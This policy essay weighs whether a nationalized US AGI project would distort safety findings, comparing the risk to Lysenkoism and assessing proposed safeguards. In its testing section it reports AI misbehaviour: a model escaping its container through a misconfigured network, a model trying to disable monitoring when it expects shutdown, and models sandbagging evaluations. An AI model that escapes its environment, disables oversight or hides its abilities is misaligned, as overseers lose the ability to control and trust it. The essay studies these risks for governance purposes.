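Governments have so far influenced AI safety research mainly from outside the companies that do it. A nationalized AGI project would put the research under the same authority that wants the results. Several American proposals describe how such an arrangement could work.

### Proposals for a state-led project

All 12 commissioners approved the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies a top defence priority. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was therefore more about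 urgency and scale than about ownership, and the recommendation does not mention safety.

Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America’s Superintelligence Project*. They propose that the Department of Energy supervise a US superintelligence project while companies do the daily work, because most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it well. Private investors would fund work on making AI more capable in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

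*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, assumes that the government has taken direct control and does not judge whether it should. It sets three priorities: to keep measuring how hard it is to make AI behave as intended, to keep the option of stopping, and to plan for what happens once AGI exists. Its seven safety features are:

- **Reporting:** Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
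- **Pauses:** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but longer halts need approval from more senior people.
- **A board:** Technical experts have legal power to refuse permission to train or use a model.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
- **Intelligence and planning:** A separate body follows China's progress and prepares for crises.
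- **Verification:** A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI.
- **Automated research:** The board limits how much authority AI systems have over the project's research and how far they may speed it up.

Two proposals from 2026 go further than contracts. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggested in an August Guardian article that the United States consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove unviable in the market. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalization without waiting for that. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the state should seize the companies without rescuing their owners.

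The Trump administration has taken smaller steps, neither of which puts AGI development under government ownership or direction. In September 2026 the president signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He then chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

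### The argument from Lysenkoism

The argument that a nationalized project would repeat Lysenko's story has five steps:

1. The political sponsor has staked its prestige or the country's security on success.
2. The same sponsor controls the project's money and senior posts.
3. Secrecy keeps outside critics from seeing the evidence.
4. If staff wrongly report that a system is safe, the mistake may not show until much later.
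5. Staff therefore learn to report that systems are safe, whatever the evidence.

Two sources make parts of this argument without relying on Soviet history. Harris and Harris warn that signs of losing control could be "ambiguous and easily dismissed", and that a project racing against China would need leaders able to resist motivated reasoning. Hastings-Woodhouse writes in *Safety Features* that, without strong safeguards, an organization's incentives will favour people with less cautious assessments.

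The sponsor's stake in success is already visible. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government announces a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." The state would have the most control over money and posts if it owned the project, but its control would also matter under Harris and Harris's plan. The government would pay for the safety research under that plan, so the people judging safety would depend on the government more than the people building the models would.

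The project would be secret to keep out spies. Harris and Harris want to move the research to remote sites under close surveillance. They also warn that many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that China recruits people with family or financial ties to China. The security problem is real, but it would also make it easy to cast suspicion on a critic with such ties. Lysenko's supporters used geneticists' foreign friendships against them in much the same way.

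The claim that staff learn to report that the system is safe relies most on historical evidence. The most extreme cases are a poor guide, because an American project would threaten careers and security clearances rather than lives. Economists' models suggest that such threats can be enough to sway what staff report when nobody checks their answers, and some government scientists in democracies do soften or withhold findings. Nobody knows how often this would happen in an American AGI project, since no such project exists.

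A sponsor can influence safety conclusions without dictating them. Stalin corrected Lysenko's speech by hand, but the Atomic Energy Commission kept Congress from seeing alarming accident figures just by not publishing them. In an AGI project, political pressure would probably matter most in close decisions, where an honest expert could defend either answer.

If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason for precautions than as a prediction.

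### Leaders who fear losing control

Political leaders would also suffer if they lost control of a powerful AI, so they have good reason to want true answers about its safety, and any fear they express may be sincere. The 12 current or former laboratory researchers whose views Harris and Harris compared typically put the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI at 10–80%. Researchers with a financial interest in the companies did not give noticeably different answers from those without one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that researchers' private statements about the danger do not simply follow their interests.

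Even a leader who wants the truth has to be able to recognize it. Beria could check the work on the Soviet bomb himself, but a president could not check an AI's behavior a year ahead in the same way.

A leader may also accept a safety risk because the alternative seems worse. Suppose a president believes that going ahead carries a 10% risk of losing control of the AGI, that stopping carries a 30% risk of China building AGI first, and that these outcomes would be equally bad. Going ahead is then the better choice. The president would be knowingly accepting a risk, which is not Lysenkoism. It would become Lysenkoism if officials reported the 10% risk as 1% to make the decision easier to defend.

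*Safety Features* takes this distinction from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which separated assessing a risk from deciding whether to accept it. The council did not want different staff for each task, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would use separate staff anyway, because of the stakes and the political pressure.

The president's 30% could also be wrong. According to *Safety Features*, several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who track China's progress to work separately from those building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

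### Tests of ability and tests of safety

Developers can test an AI model in hours, while a field trial of wheat takes a season. If tests quickly exposed false reports, staff would gain little by making them.

Outsiders can test most claims about a model's abilities. If the project's staff say that a model can find flaws in software, a doubter can give it a flawed program and check whether it finds the flaw. A safety conclusion also has to cover situations that nobody has tried, such as how the model will behave when it has more access or when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Good test results therefore can't prove a safety conclusion, however many there are, although a single bad result can disprove it.

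Harris and Harris describe one such bad result, from a test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. The model had to retrieve a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment, but the container failed to start. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found an opening that the testers had left by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. The test showed that the model was skilled and that it would leave its assigned environment to finish a task.

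Rarer behaviour is easier to miss. In other tests that Harris and Harris cite, the later model o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 2% of cases after testers led it to expect a shutdown. If a new model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 runs will show nothing wrong. Suppose that staff respond to each bad result with a superficial fix that changes nothing, then run another 50:

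| Sets of 50 runs | Chance that at least one set looks clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 90% |

A project that reported only its latest test could therefore soon show a clean result for an unchanged model without anyone falsifying data. Harris and Harris report that AI laboratories face a strong temptation to make such superficial fixes when a test reveals a dangerous ability.

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Safety Features* cites evidence that models can sometimes recognize a test and may deliberately do badly on it to hide what they can do. Repeating the same test would not correct this.

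A project could therefore describe its AI's capabilities accurately and still be wrong about whether the AI is safe. Lysenko's chilled wheat did flower, which made his false claims about yields more believable. Leaders who have watched a model solve problems their own experts could not may likewise trust its developers' assurances about safety, although the ability to solve hard problems is weak evidence that a model is safe.

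Some safety claims, however, are easy to test. If a sponsor claims that a model will refuse to help make a weapon, outsiders can try to trick the model into helping and show others how they did it. A sponsor would find it harder to maintain a false conclusion about that than about how a more powerful model will behave once it controls important systems.

### Elections and private companies

Unlike Soviet citizens, voters in a democracy can replace a sponsor who insists on a false conclusion, but only if they know about it, and a project's most important findings would be secret. Replacing the leader may not be enough, since Lysenko kept his influence for more than a decade after Stalin died. If the mistake led to an irreversible loss of control, voters could not correct it at the next election.

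Congress could act sooner. *Safety Features* notes that the Defense Department's inspector general, who audits the department and investigates complaints, reports to Congress twice a year. The department must publish these reports within 60 days, except for material whose release would endanger national security. That exception could cover much of the important information about an AGI project.

Private companies have their own reasons to understate risk, so it is fairer to compare nationalization with the present arrangement than with ideal science. Harris and Harris say commercial incentives push companies to cut corners on controlling AI. They repeatedly heard that some laboratories use their policy teams to filter what the government learns.

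Companies can also influence what counts as unsafe. Ackerman attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman's reading of this as permission for smaller disasters is unfair, because a threshold for banning a model does not make lesser harms acceptable. But Anthropic would still have helped choose the threshold for its own products.

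Having several companies makes it easier to discover an error but also gives more developers a chance to make one. If five companies each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000, so another developer would almost always be able to point out the danger.

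If a single state project had a 30% chance of error and each of the five companies had a 10% chance, the state project would still be less likely to release a dangerous system than at least one of the five companies would be. But if the state project did make the mistake, no other developer would have the evidence to correct it. These numbers are invented, and real companies' errors are not independent, because the companies use similar tests and compete in the same market.

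Chilling seed in the Soviet Union did not ruin the American wheat harvest, so countries could try different farming theories without endangering each other, but one release of an uncontrollable AI might harm everyone. *Safety Features* makes a related argument for centralization, which is that a single project could set one limit at which to pause and keep to it, while Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead. The Soviet case is therefore a better argument for having several independent judges of safety than for having several developers.

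### Sponsors who want to hear about danger

A sponsor could also demand a finding that a safe system is dangerous. Lysenkoism involved false condemnations of fields such as genetics, as well as false promises.

A government might want a finding that a model is unsafe so that it can keep a useful model for itself, punish a company or discredit a foreign competitor. American officials have been secretive about why they made Anthropic withdraw two models, so it is hard to rule out such a motive in that case. Opponents of state control worry that governments will use safety as a pretext. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or even state ownership, with safety and job protection among the reasons given.

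Pressure could come from within a project too. A safety team whose budget grows with the estimated danger has a reason to raise its estimate. *Safety Features* acknowledges that someone could halt a training run to sabotage the project and call it a safety concern. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour limits such sabotage, but it also lets managers overrule an honest warning.

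Wrongly finding danger is usually less harmful than missing it, because the project can test the system again later. But it could delay valuable uses, or give a less careful country time to get ahead. Leaders would also learn to ignore real warnings after repeated false alarms. Safeguards that reward only warnings would therefore be a mistake.

### Safeguards and the failures they address

| Safeguard | Historical failure | Weakness in the evidence |
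|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access to full records | Nobody independent inspected Lysenko's farm until 1965 | Developers have largely set the terms of outside reviews of AI |
| Protected dissent | Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap | Fear still deters people from using existing channels |
| Tests fixed in advance | Lysenko explained away failures and moved on to new promises | Nobody knows which tests would establish safety |
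| Separate funding and appointment | The government appointed 35 new academicians before the 1948 session | Politicians can often replace the people they appoint |

Outside evaluators have the best historical support, thanks to the 1965 inspection. Harris and Harris add that overseers should speak directly and constantly with researchers rather than rely on managers' reports. In a secret project, the evaluators would need security clearances and might be unable to publish. They could then do little to correct a leader unless the leader wanted the truth.

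*Safety Features* recommends handling dissent through a procedure like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three, ideally from outside the critic's chain of command, considers a technical objection. The critic can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. However, the law may not protect people who use such channels. The US office that handles whistleblowers' complaints calls the question "untested". To be protected, contractors must report a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to show for an early and uncertain sign of trouble in an AI model. One proposal would require only a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

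Scientists who are allowed to object may also have no effect on the decision. Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report and a petition opposing the use of the bomb on Japan, but the government used it anyway.

*Safety Features* compares its emergency pause with the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Toyota's experience may not carry over, because a faulty car part is easier to recognize than a dangerous tendency in an AI model, and stopping a production line for a few minutes is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a race with China.

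Fixing tests in advance would prevent some of the errors that helped Lysenko. Before training a model, the project would write down how many test runs it will do and what result would make it stop. Any later sets of runs would also count, so staff could not discard the bad ones. But the rule would still depend on the quality of the test. *Safety Features* accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project should expect to pause. A sponsor that has promised to win a race would be under great pressure to change the rule rather than pause.

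Separate appointment is the hardest safeguard to secure, because someone has to choose the people who judge safety. *Safety Features* suggests modeling its proposed board on the one that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Three members from the president's party could then decide any vote that needs only a simple majority. The most important decisions would need a supermajority. If that meant four votes out of five, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree.

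This would not protect members from dismissal. In 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But separation has worked at least once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped endorsing the summary of its predecessor's reassuring reactor study, although this took four years and an outside review.
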